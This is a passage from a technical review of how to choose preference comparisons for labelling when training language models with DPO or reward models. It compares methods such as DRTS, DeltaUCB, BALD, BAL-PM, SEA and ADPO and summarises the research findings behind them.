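DeltaQwen produced the best data for DPO and by far the worst for a reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model results to the data's lack of variety, since every comparison involves the same two models. A reward model trained on such data may learn little more than how to tell those two models apart, which would be of limited use elsewhere.

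InfoMax, which chooses the most uncertain comparisons, did worse than random choice for DPO. For the reward model, it scored 0.019 higher than random choice on RewardBench 2, but the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. So the results don't show that it helps a reward model either. Two other existing rules, which search for the best answers, did worse than random choice on both measures. They tended to compare one strong answer with another.

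AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than half of the mean gain for each of DeltaQwen, DRTS and DeltaUCB. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains are 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen, 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random choice and 0.016 for InfoMax. The rules that select for a quality gap still do better than random choice and InfoMax, but by less, and DeltaQwen no longer leads. One language model judges AlpacaEval 2 and another labelled most of the data, so some of the large gains on that benchmark may reflect preferences the two models share.

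Active selection also reduced the number of labels needed. A model trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed one trained on 60,000 random comparisons. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 chosen comparisons to match those trained on a full dataset collected without active selection. These savings don't account for the computing needed to have 30 models answer every prompt, so they matter most when labels are expensive and computing is cheap.

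The researchers repeated the tests with larger prompt collections and with two alternatives to DPO, IPO and SimPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best rules throughout. DeltaQwen's results dropped sharply with IPO and SimPO. Random choice did much better with them than with DPO when the dataset was large, so its poor results in the table may be partly specific to DPO.

The success of the gap-seeking rules is consistent with the expected-weight formula, which gives a small weight to comparisons where the policy is already confident. The rules chose comparisons where the ensemble was confident, but when DPO starts, the policy's implicit reward is the same for both responses in every comparison. The average net push is then q − 0.5, which is largest when labellers nearly all agree.

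### Learning from two weak responses

DRTS, DeltaUCB and DeltaQwen all draw on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that some comparisons can improve a policy even though neither response is better than what the policy already writes. Under the hypothesis, the preferred response must be no better than the policy's current ability, so that supervised fine-tuning on it would not help, and training on the comparison must take the policy beyond the quality of that response.

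The first test used something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially averaged 5.9. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Running DPO on comparisons that preferred three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, because the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

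The model had learned how the preferred responses differed from the rejected ones, but not how far to take that difference. This is useful when the preferred responses are more accurate, but less welcome if they also happen to be longer, since DPO could exaggerate their length in the same way.

A more realistic test replaced the preference data for Tulu 3. The original recipe used responses from strong models and labels from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from Qwen 2.5 3B with responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and assumed the 3B model's were better. Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before DPO, 63.0 after DPO on the original data, and 63.4 after DPO on the cheaper Qwen pairs. GPT-4o's labels differed from the assumed ones for about a fifth of the Qwen pairs, but using them instead gave 62.9. DPO can evidently tolerate a fair number of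 wrong labels as long as the preferred responses are better on average.

Geng and colleagues also proved that this can work in a much simpler model, where a classifier learns to prefer one teacher's answers to those of a weaker teacher. Even if both teachers are worse than the classifier, the difference between them still points towards the truth on average. The teachers' errors can prevent this if they align with the classifier's own errors, but that rarely happens when there are many dimensions.

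To see how large the quality gap should be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets, which paired the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B or 14B model, made the policy worse than before training. Both responses in these pairs were much better than the policy's own, and the policy became less likely to write either during training. The researchers suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour, though they didn't test this.

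### A wider gap or a better preferred response?

Pan and colleagues reach a different conclusion about how much the gap matters. They also started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and they graded several responses to each prompt with a reward model so that they could vary the quality of the preferred responses and the size of the gap separately. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

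Improving the preferred responses raised the score from 24.3 to 33.0 when the gap between preferred and rejected responses was large, and from 21.3 to 28.4 when it was small. Widening the gap by changing only the rejected responses added just 0.8 or 1.4 points.

Geng and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Raising the quality of the preferred responses above the policy's own level made little further difference to DPO in their experiments. The two studies used different measures of success, and AlpacaEval 2 seems especially sensitive to the choice of data. In Pan and colleagues' comparison with a large gap, better preferred responses improved the score by 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 on GSM8K.

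How much comparisons add probably also depends on how good the responses are. Fine-tuning on Pan and colleagues' best responses alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8. DPO that paired the same responses with new ones from the policy reached 37.6, so the comparisons added little. In Geng and colleagues' experiments with weak responses, fine-tuning on the responses made the policy worse, so any improvement had to come from the gap in quality between the paired responses.

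ActiveUltraFeedback suggests that a good preferred response isn't enough to make a comparison informative. The rules that searched for the best answers found strong ones, but DPO on their data worked badly because the rejected answer was often nearly as good. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO learns nothing when the preferred and rejected responses are the same, but even their small gaps in quality may have been wide enough to avoid this problem. For someone with a limited labelling budget, the safest comparison seems to be a strong response against a clearly weaker one, and there is little reason to search for the weakest response available.

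### Labels that contradict the policy

DPO gives more weight to comparisons whose labels are unlikely under the policy. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO benefits less from these comparisons than from those with likely labels, which suggests that a large weight does not make a comparison informative.

They split a labelled dataset in half, trained a policy on one half with DPO, and calculated its loss on each comparison in the other half. They did this in both directions for three random splits and averaged each comparison's losses. They called comparisons with a high average loss "difficult". The loss equals −log(1 − weight), so a trained policy would give these comparisons a large weight. A weight of 0.05 corresponds to a loss of 0.05, and a weight of 0.95 to a loss of 3.

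Across four models and two datasets, training on only the easier comparisons worked better than training on all of them. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 28.9% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the easiest half of an UltraFeedback dataset, ordered from easy to difficult. Ordinary DPO reached 12.5%, although that figure came from an earlier paper. Part of the improvement may come from length, because the selected data tended to favour longer responses. After correction for length, the win rates were 27.1% and 15.1%.

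Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult comparisons are beyond the model's capacity. A 3B model did best with the easiest 64% of one dataset and a 14B model with the easiest 81%, which fits this explanation. They also considered whether the difficult comparisons were mislabelled, but reversing the labels on the most difficult 40% didn't help.

This doesn't rule out noise. If labellers had chosen almost at random on those comparisons, about half of the labels would be wrong whether or not they were all reversed, but removing the comparisons would still help.

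Deng and colleagues provide evidence for the noise explanation. They trained a small policy on 2,000 random comparisons, calculated its margins on the rest, and split those remaining comparisons by whether the margin agreed with the existing label. They then ran DPO on Llama 3.2 3B with 2,000 comparisons from each group. The table gives win rates in percent, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Dataset | Margin strongly agrees with label | Margin near zero | Margin strongly disagrees with label | Random |
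|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 89.8 | 77.1 | 37.0 | 82.9 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | 92.3 | 81.3 | 32.0 | 84.3 |
| Reddit summaries | 30.8 | 43.0 | 19.8 | 46.5 |

Labels that strongly contradicted the small policy were the worst training data on all three datasets. The loss on them fell as quickly as on labels that agreed with the policy, so a lack of capacity can't explain the harm. The model may instead have learned the wrong thing from them.

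Another reason to avoid noisy comparisons is statistical. Deng and colleagues showed that random errors in the rewards behind the labels make the fitted differences in reward between responses smaller than the true ones. If the errors alone determined every label, the best fit would give all responses the same reward. Errors are less likely to reverse a label when the true difference is large, so these comparisons are affected less.

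The Reddit summaries are an exception, because randomly chosen comparisons did better there than even those on which margin and label agreed. Sorting by an external reward model's margins worked much better, with a win rate of 66.3%. But on the dialogue dataset, the external reward model's best group did slightly worse than random. The two sets of margins were only weakly correlated and neither was reliable on every dataset, so Deng and colleagues combined them and avoided comparisons for which either source gave a low margin.

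These findings make it harder to justify labelling comparisons just because the policy is confident about them. Before labelling, developers know the size of the margin but not whether the label will agree with it. The results suggest that if labelling such comparisons helps, it is because most labels match the policy's preference. Labels that contradicted the policy, which have the large weights, did the most damage. They may do less damage if the labellers are careful experts, because they are then more likely to be corrections than mistakes.

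Developers also cannot use these filters to avoid buying labels. Gao and colleagues' loss and the agreement between margin and label can both be calculated only once a comparison has been labelled, so the filters can only discard comparisons that someone has already paid to label.

### Responses that are nearly the same

Training on comparisons of very similar responses can harm a policy even when the label is correct, because it can lower the probability of the preferred response, an effect called likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it benign if the probability shifts to equally good responses and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

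Direct preference optimisation can make the preferred response less likely, even when the data consist of a single prompt and responses of one token each. The lost probability can go to responses with a similar meaning or the opposite one. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, and much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". Training OLMo 1B, a smaller model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

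This happens because a language model represents each token as a vector, and training on one comparison pushes the model along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so most of what they share cancels out. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No", and any token whose vector points that way gains probability.

Longer responses have the same problem. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the requests.

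To find the comparisons responsible, they derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S(preferred) · S(other) − S(preferred) · S(preferred)

Here S is the sum of the model's internal vectors at each step of writing a response, and the dot is the inner product. The score is high when the two sums are similar. Removing the high-scoring comparisons prevented the fall in refusals better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. The other similarity measures tested, including some that used the same internal vectors, were worse at identifying the harmful comparisons.

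The formula depends on which response is preferred, but developers could calculate the score for both possible verdicts before paying for a label. This makes the score more useful for planning data collection than a filter that needs the verdict first.

Responses with similar wording can differ greatly in quality, however. Two versions of an indemnity clause might differ only by the word "not", and every lawyer might prefer the same one. The label would be reliable and the gap in quality would be large, but the CHES score would probably be high. A reward model could learn an important distinction from this comparison, whereas DPO might learn it by making both clauses less likely.

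## Should the trained model's uncertainty guide collection, or a reward model's?

A comparison can be good training data for a reward model and poor data for DPO, so it matters which model's uncertainty an acquisition function measures. Developers can use the policy's uncertainty, since the policy is the model they want to improve. Or they can train a separate reward model to choose comparisons and still train the policy on the labels with DPO.

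### The case for the policy

In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) built their selection method on DPO mainly because they wanted to select data by the uncertainty of the model that makes the decisions, rather than that of a proxy. The policy will write the responses that people read, so labels need to fill its gaps rather than the proxy's.

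A reward model can have low uncertainty about a comparison that the policy has not yet learned from. Suppose five reward models all correctly predict a 95% chance that labellers will prefer an answer with a source to the same answer without one. An acquisition function based on disagreement among the five scores this comparison near zero. But at the start of DPO, the policy's margin is zero and the average net push from a label is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5.

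This example counts less against reward models than it seems to. The policy still has to be trained on the comparison, but if a reward model already predicts the verdict correctly, developers can use its prediction as the label instead of paying a person to judge it.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) give another reason to use the policy to guide collection. Their method, *ActiveDPO*, selects comparisons using gradients of the policy's implicit reward. They point out that in the older method, data that improve the reward model help the policy only if reinforcement learning then turns better scores into better responses, which it may not do. DPO trains the policy on the labels directly, so data chosen to improve the implicit reward should improve the policy as well. However, this does not always follow, because the implicit reward margins can improve while the preferred responses become less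 likely.

The argument is also weaker against a team that selects comparisons with a reward model and then trains with DPO, since that team never runs reinforcement learning. The team still risks choosing data that suit the reward model better than the policy. In tests by Melikidze and colleagues, using a reward ensemble to select pairs with a gap in quality gave good data for DPO, but using it to select pairs with the most uncertain verdicts gave poor data. How developers use the uncertainty may therefore matter more than which model it comes from.

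### Do different policies need different data?

Lin, Verma and colleagues also argue that a selection rule which ignores the policy treats all policies as if they needed the same data. They tested this assumption with Gemma-2B, a small Google model. They split a fine-tuning dataset into two non-overlapping parts by grouping examples with similar meanings, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each part. They split the preference data into three subsets in the same way, then ran DPO on every combination of starting policy and subset.

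One subset gave the second policy its best win rate and the first policy its worst. The researchers attribute this to each policy needing examples of what its own fine-tuning had left out.

Six training runs on one small model can show that the best data sometimes depend on the policy, but not how often. The researchers made the two policies differ on purpose, so the runs also can't show how large the effect is between policies with similar training. The experiment didn't use uncertainty to choose the subsets, so we don't know whether an acquisition function based on either policy's uncertainty would have found the subset that helped that policy most.

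A reward model can select different data for different policies. If the candidates are responses that the policy has just generated, two policies will supply different candidates, so the same reward model will select different comparisons.

### What a separate reward model offers

Measuring disagreement among copies of a policy requires fine-tuning billions of parameters several times. Measuring it among reward models can take less compute. A frozen language model converts each prompt and response into a vector, a long list of numbers, and several small networks with a few million parameters each turn that vector into rewards. Because the language model stays fixed, developers can compute the vectors once and retrain only the small networks after each batch of labels. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language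 Models*, with language models of up to 140 billion parameters on a single GPU.

ActiveDPO, by contrast, has to run forward and backward passes through the policy for every candidate in every round. Lin, Verma and colleagues justify the expense by arguing that human labels usually cost far more than computing, as Muldrew and colleagues also assumed.

The ensemble's weakness is that all its small networks depend on the same frozen model. If that model's vectors don't encode whether a legal citation is real, every network will miss a false one, and their agreement will look like certainty.

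A team that trains a new policy can also keep its existing reward model and go on improving it, whereas the old policy's uncertainty may be a poor guide to which data would help the new policy. But the data already selected with the reward model will be less useful to the new policy if different policies benefit from different data, as in the Gemma experiment.

Finally, a reward model can expose the policy's confident mistakes. Suppose the policy has a margin of 3 in favour of the worse response, and its uncertainty estimate is low. A rule that selects comparisons by the policy's uncertainty will skip this one, although a label would produce a large and useful correction. A separate reward model might rank the two responses the other way round, and that disagreement would be a reason to label the comparison. Such disagreements may be common, since Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation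 between a policy's margins and those of an external reward model. The two models are less likely to disagree about a mistake that both learned from the same misleading labels.

### Which reward generalises better?

The value of a reward model's disagreement depends on how often the model is right about responses unlike those in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO compares with a separate reward model on such responses. Their initial results suggested that DPO and PPO policies generalised about equally well, but they called for a more comprehensive study.

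Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained DPO's implicit reward and a separate reward model on the same comparisons, using three language models with two to seven billion parameters. They trained on one dataset at a time and measured how often each reward ranked the preferred response higher, both on held-out comparisons from that dataset and on five other datasets. The separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out comparisons and in over 90% of those on other datasets. The differences in accuracy were modest. Across all their tests with changed data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

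They also used each reward to label new responses for further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B. Ordinary DPO had reached a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. After two more rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with labels from the separate reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls poor generalisation a critical challenge for the implicit reward, but *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a more detailed study, shows that this is too simple. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. Both kinds used the same starting models, data and loss, and differed only in how the reward was computed. The table gives average accuracy in percent, where random guessing would score 50.

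| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics test | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

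The implicit reward did worse than the separate reward model when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. It did better when both were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. When they were trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, both were close to guessing.

The two studies also report different results on familiar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues found the two rewards about equal on held-out comparisons, while Razin, Lin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten percentage points on chat. Different models and training settings may explain this, but neither study shows whether they do.

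### Why wording matters to the implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues explain the sensitivity to wording by working out how one training step changes the reward of a response outside the training data. They assume that the language model's internal vectors stay fixed. For a separate reward model, the change is then proportional to

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(other))

where h is the vector for a whole prompt and response. The new response gains reward if its vector is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the other. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so the lesson can carry over to different words.

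The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and these compete with each other. Suppose the policy is equally likely to begin an answer with "Yes" or "Sure", and never begins it any other way. Training on a preferred response that begins with "Yes" makes "Yes" more likely, so "Sure" has to become less likely. The effect of training on one token depends on the coefficient

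ρ = s − p(new) − p(trained) + o

Here s is 1 if the new response has the same token as the training response and 0 otherwise. The two probabilities are of each response's token appearing at the other response's position. The overlap o is each token's probability at one position times its probability at the other, summed over all tokens. In this example, both probabilities are 0.5 and the overlap is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. For a new response that begins with "Yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. For one that begins with "Sure", ρ is −0.5, so the training step lowers the reward of a response with the same meaning.

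A simple experiment produced the same effect. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. The researchers trained all the parameters, so the result doesn't depend on keeping the vectors fixed.

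They also tested the idea that an implicit reward ranks badly because the policy must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. This resembles Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why a reward model improved their summaries. The test used graphs, sets of points with links between some of them, and a correct response listed a route that visited every point once and returned to the start. The policy never wrote a correct route, but its implicit reward picked out the correct one 99.3% of the time on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model.

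A proof shows why this is possible. The implicit reward can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by δ even if the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). If δ is 1 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A policy that initially wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts could then rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one only about once in 45 million attempts. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why the trained policies differ, as Razin, Lin and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't explain why implicit rewards are worse at ranking.

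### What low accuracy means for collection

These studies measure how accurately each reward ranks responses. They don't test whether its uncertainty identifies the comparisons most worth labelling. A less accurate model could still give a useful estimate of where it is likely to be wrong.

An implicit reward's errors are also the policy's errors. If a policy has learned to favour "Yes" but not "Sure", labels on differently worded responses could help correct this. But a reward model that has generalised to both wordings would give those comparisons a low priority. The implicit reward's poor generalisation is therefore partly a reason to look at the policy when deciding what it still needs to learn.

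The policy's uncertainty may not reveal the gap. A model that was uncertain about the paraphrases would have ranked about half of them correctly. An accuracy of 2% means the implicit reward had reversed nearly all of them. If the margins were large, a rule that selected pairs with small margins would have missed the problem.

New responses to familiar kinds of prompt differ from the existing ones mostly in wording, which favours using the separate reward model to guide collection. A project that has chat labels and is about to collect mathematics labels has less reason to trust that model.

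### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

Some of the best-known results on active selection come from experiments that never trained the policy. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to generate 100 responses to each prompt. An acquisition function selected two of them, and a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro replaced the human labeller in choosing between the two. The researchers trained a smaller reward model, built on Gemini Nano's frozen vectors, on these choices. They tested it by using it to pick the best of several Gemini Nano responses and comparing that response with an ordinary one.

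They compared four ways of choosing the two responses:

- Passive exploration takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted verdict varies most across plausible reward functions.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions at random and takes the best response according to each.

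Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer labels than passive exploration, and also did better than Boltzmann exploration and infomax. The researchers note that infomax can waste labels on responses that earlier feedback has shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on responses that might be the best.

That goal makes sense for a reward model used to pick the best response from a list. It suits DPO less well, since the policy may learn little from comparing two strong responses. DRTS, one of the better rules in Melikidze and colleagues' tests, uses a similar draw but pairs a likely best response with a likely worst one.

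### When uncertain comparisons are redundant

Melo and colleagues worked with real human verdicts on summaries of Reddit posts, and found that choosing comparisons by epistemic uncertainty alone was no better than choosing at random. Their starting point was BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), a standard rule that scores a comparison by

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

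H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a verdict is. It is 1 bit when both verdicts are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Suppose half the networks in an ensemble give the first of two indemnity clauses a 90% chance of being preferred, and the other half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The score is the difference, 0.53 bits. For the two goldfish poems, every network predicts 50%, so both terms are 1 and the score is 0. BALD therefore separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, at least when the ensemble is good.

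The problem comes from collecting labels in batches. Two nearly identical comparisons may both score highly, so the rule puts both in the same batch, even though labelling one may leave little to learn from the other. Only about 70% of the prompts in BALD's batches were distinct.

The researchers' solution, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety:

score = BALD score + c × H(prompts chosen so far, plus this one)

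The constant c sets how much variety counts. H measures how widely the prompts are spread in the frozen language model's vector space, and BAL-PM estimates it from the distances between neighbouring prompts. BAL-PM updates H after adding each comparison to the batch, so a prompt loses value as soon as a similar one goes in. The BALD scores stay the same until the new labels arrive.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict verdicts on Reddit summaries equally well. For summaries of news articles, which were not in the pool, it needed 68% fewer. The saving on Reddit summaries was about the same with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. BALD alone did beat random choice on the news articles, so its uncertainty scores had some value.

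These savings are in training a model to predict preferences. Melo and colleagues didn't train a policy on the labels, so the figures can't be carried over to DPO. The variety term needs only the prompts' vectors, so developers could also add it to a rule based on the policy's uncertainty. BAL-PM's advantage over BALD is therefore evidence for varied batches, but not evidence that a reward model's uncertainty guides collection better than the policy's.

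### A reward ensemble alongside DPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, combined a reward ensemble with a policy that trains throughout the collection. Their method, SEA, works as follows when the labellers are paid annotators:

1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. SEA picks one member of the reward ensemble at random and takes the response with the highest reward according to that member.
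3. It pairs this response with the one for which the ensemble's predicted verdicts vary most.
4. The labeller judges some of the pairs, and a random member of the ensemble labels the rest.
5. The ensemble trains only on the labeller's verdicts. The policy trains on both kinds of label with DPO.

If the labellers are users of a live product, SEA changes the third step to aim for two good responses, because users have to read both.

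The synthetic labels in the fourth step answer the objection that a reward model's certainty is a poor guide to what the policy still needs to learn. When the ensemble can predict which response an annotator would prefer, the policy can train on that prediction as a synthetic label, and the paid labels can go to comparisons that the ensemble can't predict.

The researchers tested SEA on Reddit summaries with three Pythia models, of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A large reward model labelled the comparisons and judged the results. To reach the same win rates, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as DPO trained on unselected responses from the current policy. In a separate test with the smallest model, using the ensemble to choose comparisons helped even without synthetic labels, and adding synthetic labels helped further.

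They also compared ways of choosing the pair. SEA pairs a promising response with one that makes the comparison uncertain. This trained the policy more efficiently than choosing by uncertainty alone, and both methods were more efficient than looking for two good responses. The researchers suggest that pairs of similarly good responses give DPO smaller gradients.

Using a reward model as the labeller may favour a method that depends on learning a reward model. SEA still did best when GPT-4o mini labelled the preferences instead, although the results were noisier. The policies are small and old by current standards, and all the tests used one summarisation task.

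Later work has gone in both directions. Lin, Verma and colleagues use the language model itself to select data, and they say that *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) does not. Melikidze and colleagues returned to a reward ensemble in 2026.

### Comparisons of the two approaches

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared SEA with Muldrew and colleagues' method, which uses the policy's own margins. Both used DPO, the same starting policies and the same labeller. The margin-based method saved many labels with the smallest model but almost none with the largest, and SEA did better at every size. But SEA also used synthetic labels and a different selection rule, and a large margin does not measure uncertainty.

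Lin, Verma and colleagues found the opposite. They compared ActiveDPO with APO, a method that measures uncertainty using vectors from a separate reward model. Across three language models and two tasks, policies trained on data selected with ActiveDPO generally earned higher rewards, while APO's results were inconsistent. Again, the methods differed in more than the source of their uncertainty. APO assumes that rewards are a linear function of the vectors, and the researchers' version of it, unlike ActiveDPO, did not generate new responses as the policy improved.

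In both studies the researchers' own method performed best, and neither study changed only the source of the uncertainty. Lin, Seto and colleagues controlled their further rounds of DPO better, swapping one reward for the other in the same procedure. But they used the rewards to label comparisons, not to choose which comparisons to label.

A fair test would use the same candidate responses, labeller, acquisition function and DPO training for both approaches. One would measure disagreement among reward models, and the other among copies of the policy. The test would also have to include the cost of compute, because the money spent on one extra copy of a large policy could buy many labels.

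Without such a test, cost is the better reason to choose a reward ensemble, since it hasn't been shown to select better data. Developers who use one can still check its choices against the policy's margins, which take only a forward pass through the policy and the reference policy to compute. When the ensemble and the margins strongly favour different responses, it makes sense to send the comparison to a careful labeller, because at least one of them must be wrong about what labellers usually prefer.

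## How can uncertainty be read from the model's predictions?

A team that doesn't want to maintain a reward ensemble can estimate uncertainty from the policy's own probabilities. These show how varied the policy's responses to a prompt are, and how strongly its implicit reward favours one response over another. Neither is a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty, and researchers have used them in contradictory ways. Muldrew and colleagues' Active Preference Learning requests labels for the comparisons on which the policy is most confident, whereas ADPO, from the same year, requests them only where the policy is uncertain.

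### What a single prediction leaves out

At the start of DPO, the policy predicts 50% for every comparison. It could still predict 50% for the two goldfish poems after training on a thousand labels that split evenly between them. Collecting more labels would be useful before that training but would add nearly nothing after it.

The relevant uncertainty is how much the prediction would change if the policy had learned from slightly different data. A single model can't measure this because it gives only one prediction for each comparison. The two entropies in the BALD score are then equal, so the score is zero for every comparison.

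*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which is about models that score the steps of a solution, measures aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of one model's prediction and epistemic uncertainty by the variance across an ensemble. These names can be misleading, because the entropy of one prediction reflects labellers' disagreement only if the model has already learned how often they disagree. An untrained policy's prediction of 50% has the highest possible entropy but contains no information about labellers.

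### Looking for confident mistakes

Muldrew and colleagues tried two measures in their loop. One was the policy's entropy for a prompt x:

H(x) = −(average of log π(y|x) over responses y that the policy generates)

Averaging over every possible response is impossible, so the entropy was estimated by averaging over eight generated responses. The entropy is 0 if the policy always writes the same response, and log 1,000, or about 6.9, if it is equally likely to write any of 1,000 responses.

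Entropy measures how varied the policy's responses are, which is different from uncertainty about preferences. A request for a goldfish poem has high entropy because many poems are possible, even if the policy already predicts correctly which ones people would like. A factual question can have low entropy when the policy always gives the same wrong answer.

The other measure was the size of the margin, |r̂(x, A) − r̂(x, B)|, and the rule picked the comparisons where it was largest. This was meant to find confident mistakes, but according to the expected-weight formula, it works as intended only if the policy is wrong on most of the comparisons it picks.

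One experiment on Reddit posts combined entropy and margin. It drew 8,192 prompts, kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy, generated two responses to each, and sent the 128 pairs with the largest margins to the labeller.

The experiments used two small models. GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, had to continue film reviews from IMDB in a positive tone. A Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the comparisons and judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. The researchers repeated everything with nine random seeds. The table gives average win rates in percent, against the starting model for film reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

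| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
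| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

The clearest gain was on film reviews with 256 labels, where the largest-margin rule reached 82% and random choice 76%, with standard errors below one point. By 768 labels the difference had shrunk to two points, so on this task the rule mainly made learning faster. On Reddit summaries the difference appeared later and reached four points at 512 labels, with standard errors of about one point. Choosing by entropy alone always performed about as well as random choice. The researchers recommend using the margin alone, because the combined rule wasn't consistently better and estimating entropy requires generating extra responses.

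They then compared the policy's predictions with GPT-4's verdicts. In random batches, the predictions were spread fairly evenly from confidently wrong to confidently right. The largest-margin batches contained many confident mistakes, as the researchers had hoped. This doesn't prove that the mistakes caused the improvement, since picking large margins also picks confident predictions that are correct. Deng and colleagues found that labels agreeing with a policy's margins were much better training data than labels contradicting them, so the correct predictions may have contributed to the improvement.

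Both models are tiny by current standards, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) has since tested a similar two-stage rule against random choice with modern models. *CoAct* (2026) includes a "preference certainty" baseline, which it credits to Muldrew and colleagues. That baseline picks the comparisons with the lowest certainty, which is the opposite of the original rule, so a poor result for it would not be evidence against that rule.

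### Why the first batch is random

Before training starts, every margin is zero because the policy and the reference policy are the same model. All comparisons therefore tie when ranked by margin, so the first batch selected this way is effectively random.

The results fit this. After the first 128 labels, the largest-margin rule was only one point ahead of random choice on each task, which is within the noise. For Reddit summaries, this first batch, which the rule could not improve, used a quarter of the 512-label budget.

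A smaller first batch would waste less, but it would add a round of retraining. Another option is to train the policy on an existing preference dataset first and keep the older model as the reference policy. The margins would then differ between pairs from the start, but they would reflect the preferences of that dataset's labellers.

Entropy avoids the problem because it doesn't involve the reference policy and varies between prompts even before labelling begins. It still gave no advantage in the first batch. This isn't surprising, since at that stage entropy reflects only what the policy learned from ordinary text.

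### Paying only for close calls

Ji, He and Gu (2024) introduced ADPO, short for active direct preference optimisation, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. It uses the same margin as Active Preference Learning, but compares its size with a threshold, Γ:

- If the size of the margin is below Γ, ADPO buys a label.
- Otherwise, it trains on the verdict that the policy predicts, known as a pseudo-label.

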